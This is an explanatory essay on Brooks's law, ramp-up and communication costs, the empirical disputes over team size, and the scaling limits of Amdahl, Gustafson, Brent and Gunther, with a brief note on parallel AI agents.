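# Brooks's law and the limits of parallelizing intellectual work

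## What did Brooks claim about adding people to a late project?

Brooks's law is a rule of thumb in software engineering: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Fred Brooks stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on running large programming projects, and warned that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". He also described a broader limit that applies to work of any kind. If a job consists of steps that must follow one another, extra workers cannot finish it sooner than that sequence allows. Brooks put the two ideas within a few lines of each other, and people who quote him often treat them as one.

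### OS/360

Brooks had led the development of IBM's System/360 hardware, a family of compatible computers announced in April 1964, and had already agreed to leave and start a computer science department at the University of North Carolina. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Fred Brooks* (2007), he recalled that the machines were on track but the software was in trouble, so in February 1964 he asked his boss to let him spend his remaining months rescuing it. The large operating system, OS/360, was still in trouble that summer, and Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's chief executive, persuaded him to stay another year. The staff peaked at about 1,000 people, and Brooks put the software budget at roughly $400 million in 1964 dollars. A first version came out in the spring of 1965, but it was slow, and he dated the first respectable one to November.

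Brooks writes in his book that OS/360 was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and performed poorly until several releases after the first. When Watson asked him how managing the hardware had differed from managing the software, Brooks had no answer ready, but five years later he had a draft of the book.

### People and months

A man-month is the work one person does in a month, and managers of the time estimated jobs in that unit. By that measure, a job of 12 man-months would take one person a year, three people four months, or twelve people one month. Brooks agreed that cost is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but said that progress is not. A manager who plans in man-months assumes, usually without noticing, that people and months are interchangeable.

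Whether they do depends on the job. Brooks sketched four curves of finishing time against number of workers, one for each kind of task:

- Perfectly divisible tasks, such as reaping wheat or picking cotton. The workers have no need to talk to each other, so twice as many pickers take half the time.
- Indivisible tasks. Bearing a child takes nine months however many women the manager assigns, and the curve is flat. Brooks put many software tasks here because debugging is sequential: programmers often have to fix one fault before they can see the next.
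- Divisible tasks that need communication. More workers still help, but by less than an even trade, because talking is now part of the job.
- Tasks with complex interrelationships, where every part affects many others. Finishing time falls at first, flattens out and then rises, as each new person costs the group more in communication than he or she contributes.

He thought building a software system was a task of the last kind, with long indivisible stretches. His rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to testing the components and a quarter to testing the whole system. If those proportions are right, adding enough programmers to halve the coding time shortens the schedule by only a twelfth. Many of the projects he examined were on time until system testing began, so their managers learned of the delay when there was hardly any time left.

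### What a newcomer costs

In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a chapter he added for the book's twentieth anniversary, Brooks (1995) listed three ways that adding people increases the total effort: redividing the work, training the new people, and communicating more.

Dividing the work again is not trivial, because a project is at least half built by the time anyone knows it is late. Roth's *Quoted Often, Followed Rarely* (2005), an interview with Brooks in *Fortune*, has Brooks's plainest explanation. Sometimes a manager can split an existing piece in two and give half to a new person. Often, though, the boundaries between pieces have to move, so somebody must work out new ones, and the programmers must throw away some of what they built to fit the old ones.

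When people cite the law, they usually have in mind the time lost to training. This is now called ramp-up, and it includes both the time a newcomer needs to become productive and the time others spend teaching. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Only the people already doing the work can teach them, and they have to stop working to do it. Brooks told Roth that newcomers also introduce errors into the product for a while.

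Brooks (1995) described an extreme case of this in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*. He had seen companies make about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another. Every time, the new team in effect started over, even with good documentation, well-advanced designs and some of the original staff. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that much of what a team knows about its project is never written down. In 1974, just before Brooks's book appeared, the trade magazine *Datamation* printed an extract, also titled *The Mythical Man-Month*. It includes an estimate by V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can increase its staff by at most 30 percent a year. Vyssotsky thought faster hiring strains the informal structure through which people find things out.

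Of the extra work that comes with adding people, communication can grow fastest. If each worker must coordinate separately with every other, n workers form n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each has n−1 colleagues and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Growing a team from three people to twenty multiplies the workforce by less than seven but increases the number of pairs from 3 to 190, a factor of more than sixty.

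Adding people can reduce the total time a group has for work other than communication. For example, if every pair needed one hour of conversation a week and everyone worked 40 hours, each person in a group of three would lose 2 hours. In a group of twenty, each would lose 19, leaving 420 hours for other work across the group. Thirty people would have only 330 hours left, and forty-one would have none. Meetings of three or more would take up still more time. Real teams do not need every pair to talk, and Brooks stated the formula for tasks in which each part must be coordinated with each other part. The total number of pairs is therefore an upper limit on how many must talk, and good organization consists largely of keeping the actual number below it.

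Brooks cited data from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM who had studied nine large systems and sorted them by how much the programmers and the parts of the system interacted. Brooks reported that programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per man-year where there were very few interactions, 5,000 where there were some and 1,500 where there were many. That is nearly a sevenfold difference, but communication may not account for all of it. Systems with many interactions are probably also harder to write. Brooks himself raised this doubt about similar figures from Bell Labs, asking whether the harder programs had needed more people or had taken more effort because managers assigned more people to them.

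### The worked example

The book's case for the law rests on an invented project. A manager estimates a job at 12 man-months and assigns three people for four months, with a milestone due at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone after two months instead of one. The manager still wants to finish on time.

Suppose only the first stage was underestimated. The other three stages need 3 man-months each, so 9 man-months of work remain, with two months to do it. That requires four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three. During the third month, one of the experienced people trains the two newcomers, so the three of them spend 3 man-months on something that was not in the estimate. The other two experienced people complete 2 man-months of the original work.

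| | Keep three people | Add two people |
|---|---|---|
| Work left at the end of month 2 | 9 man-months | 9 man-months |
| Original work done in month 3 | 3 man-months | 2 man-months |
| Work left at the end of month 3 | 6 man-months | 7 man-months, plus re-division and longer testing |
| People working from month 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Finish, counting only training | end of month 5 | about 4.4 months |

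So at the end of month three, 7 man-months of the original work remain, plus a longer system test and whatever work the team lost when it divided three parts into five. Five trained people can do only 5 man-months of work in the one month left. They will miss the deadline, and Brooks concluded that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

The last row of the table is not in Brooks's book, and it suggests that his argument is weaker than its reputation. Counting only the time lost to training, the enlarged team finishes more than two weeks before the original three people would have. The two plans tie at the end of month five only if re-dividing the work and extra testing take another 3 man-months, and Brooks did not estimate either. Since even this would not make the project later, he based that conclusion partly on the observation that a manager who sees no improvement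 after month three will be tempted to add still more people, and partly on a second version of the example.

In that version, every stage was underestimated by the same factor, so 18 man-months remain and the manager adds six people. Brooks left the calculation to the reader. If all three veterans spend month three teaching and get nothing else done, nine trained people then face 18 man-months of work and finish at the end of month five. Three people alone would finish at the end of month eight. For the larger team to finish later than that, re-division, testing and communication would have to take more than 27 man-months, over twice the original estimate for the whole job. That might happen on a tangled enough system, but the example cannot show it. The law depends on how large this unquantified extra work is in practice, which its later critics also questioned.

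Brooks advised the manager either to set a new date late enough that it would not slip again or to cut the task down deliberately, because hasty design and incomplete testing would otherwise cut it down.

### One mind, many hands

Brooks also wanted few people on a design for a reason unrelated to the schedule. He thought a system should have conceptual integrity, meaning that it should reflect one set of design ideas throughout, even if good features that do not fit have to be left out. He considered this the most important matter in system design because it determines how easy the product is to use. He argued that it requires the design to come from one person, or from a very small number of people who agree.

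He had learned this from his own mistake. When IBM had to write the external specifications for OS/360, which describe in full what the user would see, the manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the work to the 150. They took the same three extra months, the specifications were worse, and he estimated that the resulting lack of unity added a year to debugging. More than forty years later, he told the Computer History Museum that it was the worst decision he made on the project. The ten never did the work, so the comparison rests on Brooks's judgment alone of what they would have produced.

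Still, a handful of people cannot write an operating system quickly. OS/360 took about 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks imagined ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed another sevenfold gain because such a small team would lose less time to communication. They would need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and by then the product might be obsolete.

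Brooks's solution was the surgical team, proposed by Harlan Mills of IBM. One chief programmer, the "surgeon", specifies, designs, writes and tests a whole segment of the system. Nine others support the surgeon: a copilot who knows all the code and argues about the design, an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert in the programming language. The surgeon makes the design decisions, so the members do not bargain over them. If a project divides 200 people into twenty such teams, only the twenty surgeons need to coordinate, which cuts the possible pairs from 19,900 to 190. A system architect above them designs the whole system from the top down and leaves others to build it. As evidence for the surgical team, Brooks could cite one small trial, which went very well.

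Brooks later changed his mind about how much the teams should know of each other's work. On OS/360, every programmer received a copy of the project workbook, which grew past 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued instead for dividing a program into modules with well-defined interfaces and keeping the inside of each module private to its programmer. Brooks dismissed this in 1975 as a recipe for disaster, but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right. This matters for Brooks's law because a new programmer who needs to know only a module's interface has much less to learn and fewer people to consult.

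### A narrow claim and a wide one

Brooks's law proper is a narrow claim about late software projects. It depends on veterans stopping their own work to teach people who join midway, and on tasks being divided again to include the newcomers. Someone who joins on the first day causes much less of this disruption. Cleaner modules, better documentation or a different kind of worker could weaken the law or stop it from applying.

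Directly after stating the law, Brooks made the wide claim that the number of months a project needs depends on its sequential constraints, and the number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. A manager can therefore always plan for fewer people and more months, but not for the reverse. The wide claim rests on serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Even if training and communication took no time, a pregnancy would still take nine months. A late project that recovers after hiring is evidence against the narrow claim but not against the wide one. Brooks did not measure how much intellectual work is sequential, like pregnancy, and how much can be divided, like picking cotton.

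Brooks was also writing about people rather than AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and seeing the results, until a task is done. Copies are instances of the same model running at the same time, with identical weights (the numbers that training sets) but separate working memory. New copies need no recruiting and start with the same general training as the rest, which might remove much of the ramp-up. But each copy still has to find out what the others have done, and adding copies doesn't shorten a chain of dependent steps.

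## Does adding people really make a late project later?

A manager who adds people to a late project learns when it ships, but not when it would have shipped with the original team. This missing comparison helped change the mind of the software engineer Steve McConnell, who had advocated Brooks's law for years. His *Brooks' Law Repealed* (1999) asks whether such a project is later than a careful estimate or only later than one that was never realistic.

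### Later than what?

McConnell's example is a project with a 12-month schedule. In month 9 the manager proposes adding two people, but the developers object that they are 75 percent done and that newcomers would only delay them. In month 11 they admit that they will miss the date. The manager adds the two people and moves the release to month 14, but the software comes out in month 16 with much less functionality than planned. The developers blame Brooks's law. But the team that set the 14-month date had just missed the 12-month one, so missing the new date is poor evidence that the newcomers did any harm. Without them, the release might have come earlier or later than month 16.

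Estimates this bad were common. McConnell cited a report by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which the average business-systems project overran its original schedule by 120 percent and more than half of the late projects had also dropped significant features. He also argued that managers rarely know how far along a project is, since most teams believe they are 90 percent done throughout the second half of the work. A team may think it will finish in three weeks, too soon to train anyone, when it has six months left.

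Suppose that adding people slows a project only by taking up experienced people's time for training. A newcomer produces nothing for r months, and training takes up a fraction f of one experienced person's time over those months. After T months the newcomer has done T − r months of work and the project has lost f × r months to training, so it gains once T exceeds r(1 + f). In Brooks's example one veteran trains two newcomers for a month, so r is 1 and f is one half, and the project gains after a month and a half. If training took three months with the same f, it would gain after four and a half. On these assumptions, adding people delays a project that has less than r(1 + f) months left and speeds up one that has more.

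McConnell reached much the same conclusion without a formula. He accepted that adding people to any project eventually does harm, but he thought this point came later than Brooks's law implies, and that most late projects are much further from completion than their managers believe. He advised adding staff to a chaotic late project. He called Brooks's month of training "absurdly conservative" for a project only two months old, though he gave no measurements of his own. He argued convincingly that bad estimates and tracking can make the law look truer than it is. But he also claimed that managers can easily identify the circumstances in which the law holds, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that most of them don't know how much work is left.

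### Simulated projects

Nobody can run the same project twice, so Tarek Abdel-Hamid of the Naval Postgraduate School in California and Stuart Madnick of MIT simulated one. Their system-dynamics model of software development is a set of equations for quantities that affect each other over time. When the simulated project falls behind, its manager hires more people. They arrive after a delay and slow progress further while they learn the project, which affects the manager's next decision.

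*The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used such a model to simulate the staffing of an actual software project. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) examined how often people left, how fast the project hired and how quickly new people settled in. These rates could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent.

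In their 1991 book *Software Project Dynamics*, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. They found it much safer to add people early, because newcomers slow a project down at once and need weeks to make up for it.

Brooks discussed this result in 1995, together with a simpler model by Richard Stutzke. Stutzke had tested his model against a real project that slipped midway, doubled its staff and still met its original date, which is a counterexample to the law as Brooks worded it. Brooks still defended his wording as "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth", meaning the crudest approximation possible, with no corrections for circumstances. He meant it to warn managers who would otherwise add people by reflex. He also pointed out that neither model included the work of dividing the project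 up again. His own example depended heavily on this work, so the models may understate the harm of adding people.

A 1999 simulation study by Hsia, Hsu and Kung, whose conclusion appears in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, examined when the delay occurs. They too found that adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the project only when the tasks were sequential enough. The project might still finish on time if it could still use more people and the schedule had room to absorb them. In their model, then, Brooks's narrow claim about late projects holds only where his wide claim about sequential work already limits the schedule. They also cited an earlier study by Gordon and Lamb, which recommended adding more people than seem necessary, and adding them early.

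All these results depend on the learning times and training effort that the modelers chose. The results show that the law can fail under reasonable assumptions, but not how often it fails in practice.

### How far money can shorten a schedule

Adding people to a project that is not yet late can shorten it, but only up to a limit. Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software cost estimation, worked on this limit in the 1980s, and McConnell returned to it in a 2006 book under the name "shortest possible schedule". The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer has since popularized the result. In *A theorem of software engineering*, Meyer says that extra money and staff can shorten a project's nominal schedule, the duration that a standard estimate gives as the optimum, by at most 25 percent, and at a rising cost. If the nominal plan is three developers for a year, the software will take at least nine months,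 whatever the budget.

Meyer considers this close to a universal property, "confirmed by numerous experimental studies". His evidence is a chart from McConnell's book that overlays several curves, each from a published empirical study or a cost model. The curves show different costs and limits for schedule compression, but none goes beyond 25 percent.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Boehm's cost model, COCOMO, is a formula fitted to records of finished projects, and 75 percent of the nominal schedule is the shortest setting a planner can choose in it. The floor is also a percentage of an estimate, so a team could beat it easily if the estimate was padded, or might never get near it if the estimate was optimistic. The 75 percent figure is probably best treated as a rule of thumb among professional software estimators.

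We would expect a minimum schedule if some of the work has to be done in sequence, but communication or hiring delays could also produce one, and the curves don't show which cause is responsible. Meyer emphasizes instead that a well-run project can shorten its schedule by up to a quarter by adding people. He regards Brooks's law as mostly a description of bad management.

*An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* (2009), by QSM, a company that sells estimation tools, compared large-team projects in QSM's database with the industry average. The large teams did not take notably longer overall. On small systems they did as well as the average or slightly better, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Their projects cost three times the average at 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average at one million. Large teams also left more defects.

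These figures come from a vendor's short post, which does not give the number of projects. QSM suspected that some teams were so big because their projects were already in trouble. If so, the trouble may explain part of the cost. The comparison also does not account for when people joined. QSM said it was "hard to tell" whether adding staff to a late project makes it later.

### The open-source dispute

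Companies rarely publish records of who did what on a project, but open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, publish nearly everything. GitHub hosts the full history of millions of projects, recorded as commits, which are saved sets of changes. Two research teams at ETH Zurich used such histories to study whether each person produces more or less as a team grows, and reached opposite conclusions.

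Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, divided the histories of 164 projects into five-day windows and counted the active developers, c, and their commits, R, in each window. They then modeled R as proportional to c^β. As the number of developers grows, commits per developer stay constant if β is 1 and rise if β is above 1, which is called superlinear growth. They found an average β of about 4/3, which means that doubling the number of active developers multiplies the number of commits by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5.

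Sornette and colleagues proposed two explanations for this superlinear growth. Developers may prompt each other to work, as when one person fixes a bug in another's commit. Larger groups may also be more likely to include one of the rare people who do most of the work. If the share of developers with more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, and μ is below 1, the most prolific person accounts for a substantial part of the total, and the total grows as c^(1/μ), where c is the number of developers. This would produce superlinear growth even if nobody helped anyone else. For the Apache web server, however, they measured a μ of about 0.92, which predicts a growth exponent β of only about 1.1, while the measured β was 1.5. Prolific individuals therefore seem to explain only part of the effect there. They also reported that superlinear growth occurs mainly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers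 in total, and acknowledged that their sample favored successful projects.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in 58 popular GitHub projects, each with at least 50 developers, and more than 580,000 commits in total. They counted everyone who had committed in the past 295 days as a team member, because developers who go longer without committing have less than a 10 percent chance of returning. They measured each week's output by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the old code into the new.

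*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019) compares the two studies. Its title contrasts the saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts with French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann's finding that people contribute less individually as their group grows. In Scholtes's data, output per team member was proportional to team size to the power −0.86, so doubling the team cut each member's output by about 45 percent. When output was measured in commits instead of characters, the exponent was −0.75, and doubling the team cut each member's output by about 40 percent. Individual weeks varied enormously around these trends.

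Both results could come from the same project. The invented numbers in this table show how the choice of measure can reverse the answer.

| | Early week | Later week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers active that week | 5 | 10 | × 2 |
| Developers active in the past 295 days | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Commits | 10 | 25 | × 2.5 |
| Characters changed | 4,000 | 5,000 | × 1.25 |
| Commits per active developer | 2 | 2.5 | up |
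| Commits per team member | 0.10 | 0.08 | down |
| Characters per active developer | 800 | 500 | down |

Counting only the people active in a given week leaves out anyone who spent it reading, reviewing or waiting, and it guarantees at least one commit for each developer counted. The 295-day window counts too many people, because it includes those who made one fix and never came back. Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without one-time contributors and got the same result, so those contributors cannot fully explain it. They also objected to counting commits. Programmers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts, so the count can rise faster than the amount of code.

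Maillart and Sornette replied that averages mislead when a few people do most of the work, and that Scholtes had studied only large projects, where superlinear growth is weak. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested the argument about project size by applying each team's method to the other team's projects.

| Superlinear projects | Sornette's sample | Scholtes's sample |
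|---|---|---|
| By Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| By Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

Gut and Goldman found a bias in both the method and the choice of projects, but the method mattered much more. They could reproduce Sornette's averages only by discarding every 250-day period in which β did not differ from zero with high statistical confidence. That filter tends to remove periods in which extra developers added little, which are evidence against superlinear growth. Without the filter, the number of projects with falling output per person rose from 1 to 14 in Sornette's sample and from 3 to 16 in Scholtes's.

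The bias in Scholtes's method came from the start of each project. Developers often write a lot of code privately before first publishing it, so a tiny team appears to produce a huge amount in a few days. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of superlinear projects from 29 to 65 in Sornette's sample and from none to 11 in Scholtes's.

In the original studies, the shares of superlinear projects differed by 99 percentage points. Applying both methods to all the projects reduced the gap to 85 points, and also correcting the two biases reduced it to 49. About half of the disagreement remains unexplained. The studies counted team members over different time windows, which could account for some of it, but Gut and Goldman did not vary the lengths of the windows.

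Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, had meanwhile built a better sample. Most GitHub projects are tiny, so a random sample contains few large teams. They sorted projects into ten bands by team size, from 2–4 people up to 872–1,711, and drew from each, which gave 201 projects and more than 3 million commits. Output per person fell as team size increased on all eight measures they used, which ranged from commit counts to measures of the code's complexity. Considered on its own, a doubling of team size was associated with a 13 to 21 percent drop in output per person.

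Gote and colleagues emphasize a larger drop, of 22 to 30 percent, which they obtained by controlling for how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of the editing was of other people's code. That adjustment is debatable because people who write more code probably also edit more of their colleagues' code, so controlling for those edits partly controls for output too. Team size alone explained at most about 13 percent of the variation between teams.

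Three of the four authors had also written the 2016 study, so an outside check was useful. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the central analysis on ten of the projects, using four different programs to extract data from code histories. With all four programs, larger teams produced less per person on each of three output measures. The figures for who edited whose code varied much more between programs, and one changed sign with one of the programs. That instability is another reason to prefer the unadjusted estimate.

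There is fairly good evidence that output per person falls as large open-source teams grow. Small teams are harder to judge. Gut and Goldman describe work by Murić and colleagues, who found that output grew faster than the number of contributors in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the effect weakened beyond ten. Those projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally, an arrangement that resembles Brooks's surgical team.

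### Output per person and delivery dates

Adding people can shorten a project even if each person then produces less. Suppose a job that divides perfectly would take ten people twelve months. If twenty people each produce 30 percent less, the high end of Gote and colleagues' range, they do the work of fourteen and finish in about eight and a half months. The job costs more but ends sooner, as in Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulations.

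Adding people reduces a team's total output only if output per person falls faster than the team grows, which means an exponent below −1. Scholtes's steepest figure was −0.86, and Gote's ranged from −0.20 to −0.52. Hoess and colleagues got exponents between −1.03 and −1.21 on one measure, Halstead effort, which estimates how hard code is to write from the number and variety of its symbols. That result is too fragile to support the law, because the original data for the same ten projects gave only −0.35, and Hoess's team was missing some of the original code and had to reconstruct part of the calculation.

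These exponents also leave out most of what Brooks described. They come from comparing teams of different sizes over months or years, while he was concerned with the weeks after new people arrive. A team of twenty can be faster than a team of ten, but a team can still lose time while growing from ten to twenty. The studies also don't show whether the extra code brought a release closer, since hundreds of commits won't move the date if everyone is waiting for one difficult component elsewhere.

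Open-source projects are an odd test of the law. Many have no deadline and no manager who adds people to meet one. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because a mature and popular project can attract many contributors when it needs less new code. The evidence from companies is thinner and less clear. Gut and Goldman cite an analysis of industry projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases could not establish with statistical confidence whether larger scale helped or hurt productivity.

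Almost none of this research follows projects that were late and then gained people. Stutzke's project was running late, added people, and met its original date, but one success cannot show how often other late projects would do the same.

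## How much faster can a job get with unlimited workers?

Extra people may help less than a manager hoped because they wait for each other's results or spend too long in meetings. Records of real teams rarely show how much each of these slowed the work. We can calculate their effects separately by setting one delay to zero and working out how much the other still slows the job.

### Work and depth

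We can draw any job as a set of steps, with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. The table lists the steps and arrows of a small, invented programming job.

| Step | Hours | Needs the result of |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the design | 4 | nothing |
| Write the database code | 6 | the design |
| Write the screens | 5 | the design |
| Write the manual | 3 | the design |
| Join the database code and the screens | 2 | both pieces of code |
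| Test the whole program | 4 | the joined program |

Total work, W, is the number of hours one worker would need to do every step, which is 24 here. Serial depth, D, is the number of hours in the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Here that chain is the design, the database code, the joining and the testing, which take 16 hours. Two people can finish in 16 hours if one does the chain while the other writes the screens and then the manual. A third person could start the manual sooner, but the job would still take 16 hours.

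Leiserson's MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Task-Parallel Algorithms I* (2022) gives the two limits behind this result. In one hour, n workers can do at most n hours of work, so the job takes at least W/n hours. A step also can't start until the steps it depends on have finished, so the job takes at least D hours. The job therefore takes at least max(W/n, D) hours, and the speedup can't exceed W/D, which is 1.5 for the small job.

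If communication is free and any worker can do any step, a real schedule can get close to this minimum by following one crude rule, that nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. To see why, divide the job into one-hour steps. All n workers can be busy for at most W/n hours, because each such hour uses up n hours of work. In any other hour somebody is idle, so under the rule the others must already be working on every step that is ready. The longest remaining chain begins with one of those steps, so it gets an hour shorter, which can happen at most D times because the longest chain starts out D hours long. The whole job therefore takes at most about W/n + D hours.

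This is Brent's bound, after the computer scientist Richard Brent. The sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one, so a team that follows the rule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible schedule. *Algorithm Theory* (Kuhn, 2019) gives a slightly tighter version, (W − D)/n + D.

A job with 1,000 hours of work and a longest chain of 100 hours would take ten workers between 100 and 190 hours. A hundred workers would need between 100 and 109 hours, so adding more could save at most nine hours. Leiserson advises programmers to aim for a W/D about ten times the number of processors. To keep ten workers almost fully busy on this job, the longest chain would have to be about 10 hours.

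Serial depth depends on how people choose to do a job. Someone who adds 1,024 numbers one after another performs 1,023 additions, and each has to wait for the one before. A group could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and so on. That also takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds. Brent proved in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) that enough processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression containing n numbers and variables in about 4 log₂ n steps. So a long chain of steps may only mean that nobody has found a better plan, although for some problems computer scientists have proved, or strongly suspect, that the chain can't be made much shorter.

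### The same job or a bigger one

Amdahl's law is the best-known version of the serial limit. Suppose only one person at a time can work on a fraction s of the job, and the rest can be split evenly among n workers. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/n of the time one person would need, so the speedup is 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). As n grows, the speedup approaches 1/s. If 10 percent of the work is serial, no number of workers can do the job more than ten times as fast as one person.

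Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against people who thought that computers could advance only by linking many processors together (Amdahl 1967). He gave no equation, but noted that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for "data management housekeeping", that this share had barely changed in ten years, and that the work looked sequential. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

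Two decades later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results that seemed to contradict this. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical programs, with serial fractions between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the group measured 1,016 to 1,021.

This happened because they had given the larger machine larger problems. Gustafson argued that people with more processors usually use them to solve larger problems, such as simulating a beam or a fluid in finer detail, and wait about as long as before. He therefore held the running time fixed and let the parallel part of the work grow with the number of processors, n. If the serial part takes up a fraction s of that running time, n processors do s + (1 − s)n times as much work as one processor would do in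 the same time.

The table uses both formulas with s at 10 percent. In the first two columns of results, the workers share a fixed job of 1,000 hours. In the last column, they always work for 1,000 hours, 100 of which are serial.

| Workers | Hours for the fixed job | Speedup on the fixed job (Amdahl) | Work done in a fixed time (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 190 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
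| 100 | 109 | 9.2 | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 9.9 | 900.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | no limit |

The two laws don't conflict. In the last column, ten workers do 9,100 hours of work, of which 100 hours, or 1.1 percent, are serial. Putting 1.1 percent into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 9.1. Amdahl's law gives the time a group needs to finish a given job, which is what the manager of a late project wants to know. Gustafson's law gives the amount of work a group can finish by a given date, which matters more to a company with a long list of unrelated products to build.

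Gustafson's result depends on the serial part staying the same size as the job grows. He called this a first approximation, and one of his own examples fits it poorly. He listed the number of time steps in a simulation among the things users increase on a bigger machine, but each step needs the result of the one before, so adding steps lengthens the sequence that must run in order.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both laws to people who work with AI agents. The agents replace the processors, routine subtasks are the parallel part, and work new enough to need human judgment is the serial part. In that model, more agents can't speed up a novel task much, but they can help a person get through many more routine ones.

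For 1,000 hours of work with a 100-hour chain, the times in the Amdahl column are also the longest that Kuhn's version of Brent's bound allows. Amdahl's formula describes the worst case, in which everyone else waits while one worker completes the whole chain. If the other work can proceed alongside the chain, the job finishes sooner, though never in less than 100 hours.

### When every pair has to talk

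So far we have assumed that communication adds no overhead. Amdahl estimated the overhead for the smallest possible team, two processors sharing one memory. They would need about 2.2 times the hardware of a single processor but do only about 1.8 times the work, because they would sometimes try to use the same part of the memory at once.

For a larger team, suppose that each pair of workers must coordinate, and that this takes c hours from each of the two over the whole job. Each person then does an equal share of the work and also spends c hours with every colleague:

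T(n) = W/n + c(n − 1)

As a team grows, each person's share of the work shrinks, but the time each person spends with colleagues rises. If the job takes W hours of work and each person spends c hours with each colleague, the total time per person is lowest with about √(W/c) people, when the two parts are roughly equal. With 1,000 hours of work and 2.5 hours per colleague, that is √400, or 20 people.

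| People | Work per person (hours) | Coordination per person (hours) | Finishing time (hours) | Total paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 22.5 | 122.5 | 1,225 |
| 20 | 50 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 1,950 |
| 40 | 25 | 97.5 | 122.5 | 4,900 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 997.5 | 1,000 | 400,000 |

Forty people take exactly as long as ten, at four times the cost, and 400 take as long as one. Even a team of the best size spends nearly half its time coordinating.

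Whether a bigger job justifies a bigger team depends on what c measures. If c is a fixed number of hours per pair for the whole job, the fastest team size grows with the square root of the work, so a job with four times the work needs twice as many people and takes about twice as long. If each pair instead spends an hour coordinating in every 40-hour week, the fastest team has 20 or 21 people for a job of any size.

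Now suppose the job also has a chain of 100 hours. Twenty people would need 97.5 hours for their work and coordination, but the chain takes 100, so serial depth sets the limit, as it does for every team of 16 to 25 people. Smaller teams take longer than 100 hours because each person has more work to do, and larger teams do because each person has more coordination. Halving the coordination time would not lower the 100-hour minimum.

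The universal scalability law, by the performance analyst Neil Gunther, combines both limits in one formula. It divides the number of workers by one plus two penalties. One penalty grows with the number of other workers and represents waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. The other grows with the number of pairs and represents the effort of keeping everyone's information consistent:

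speedup = n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

If κ is zero, this is Amdahl's law with σ as the serial fraction. If σ is zero and κ is c/W, it is the pairwise formula above. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) shows that the speedup peaks at √((1 − σ)/κ) workers and falls beyond that. For the 1,000-hour job with a σ of 0.1 and a κ of 0.0025, the peak is at 19 people, who finish in about 192 hours. This again assumes that everyone else waits during the serial part. The best possible time is therefore between 100 and 192 hours, depending on how much other work can be done during the serial part.

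Gunther compared the pairwise penalty to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. But he developed the formula for computers, and "universal" refers to every kind of computer architecture. Engineers usually estimate σ and κ by fitting the curve to measurements of a running system. Nobody can look up these values for a team in advance, so for human groups the law shows what shapes the curve can take but not where it peaks.

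### Fewer pairs

Members of the largest open-source projects almost certainly don't coordinate with every colleague. Organizations avoid doing so mainly through hierarchy and modular design.

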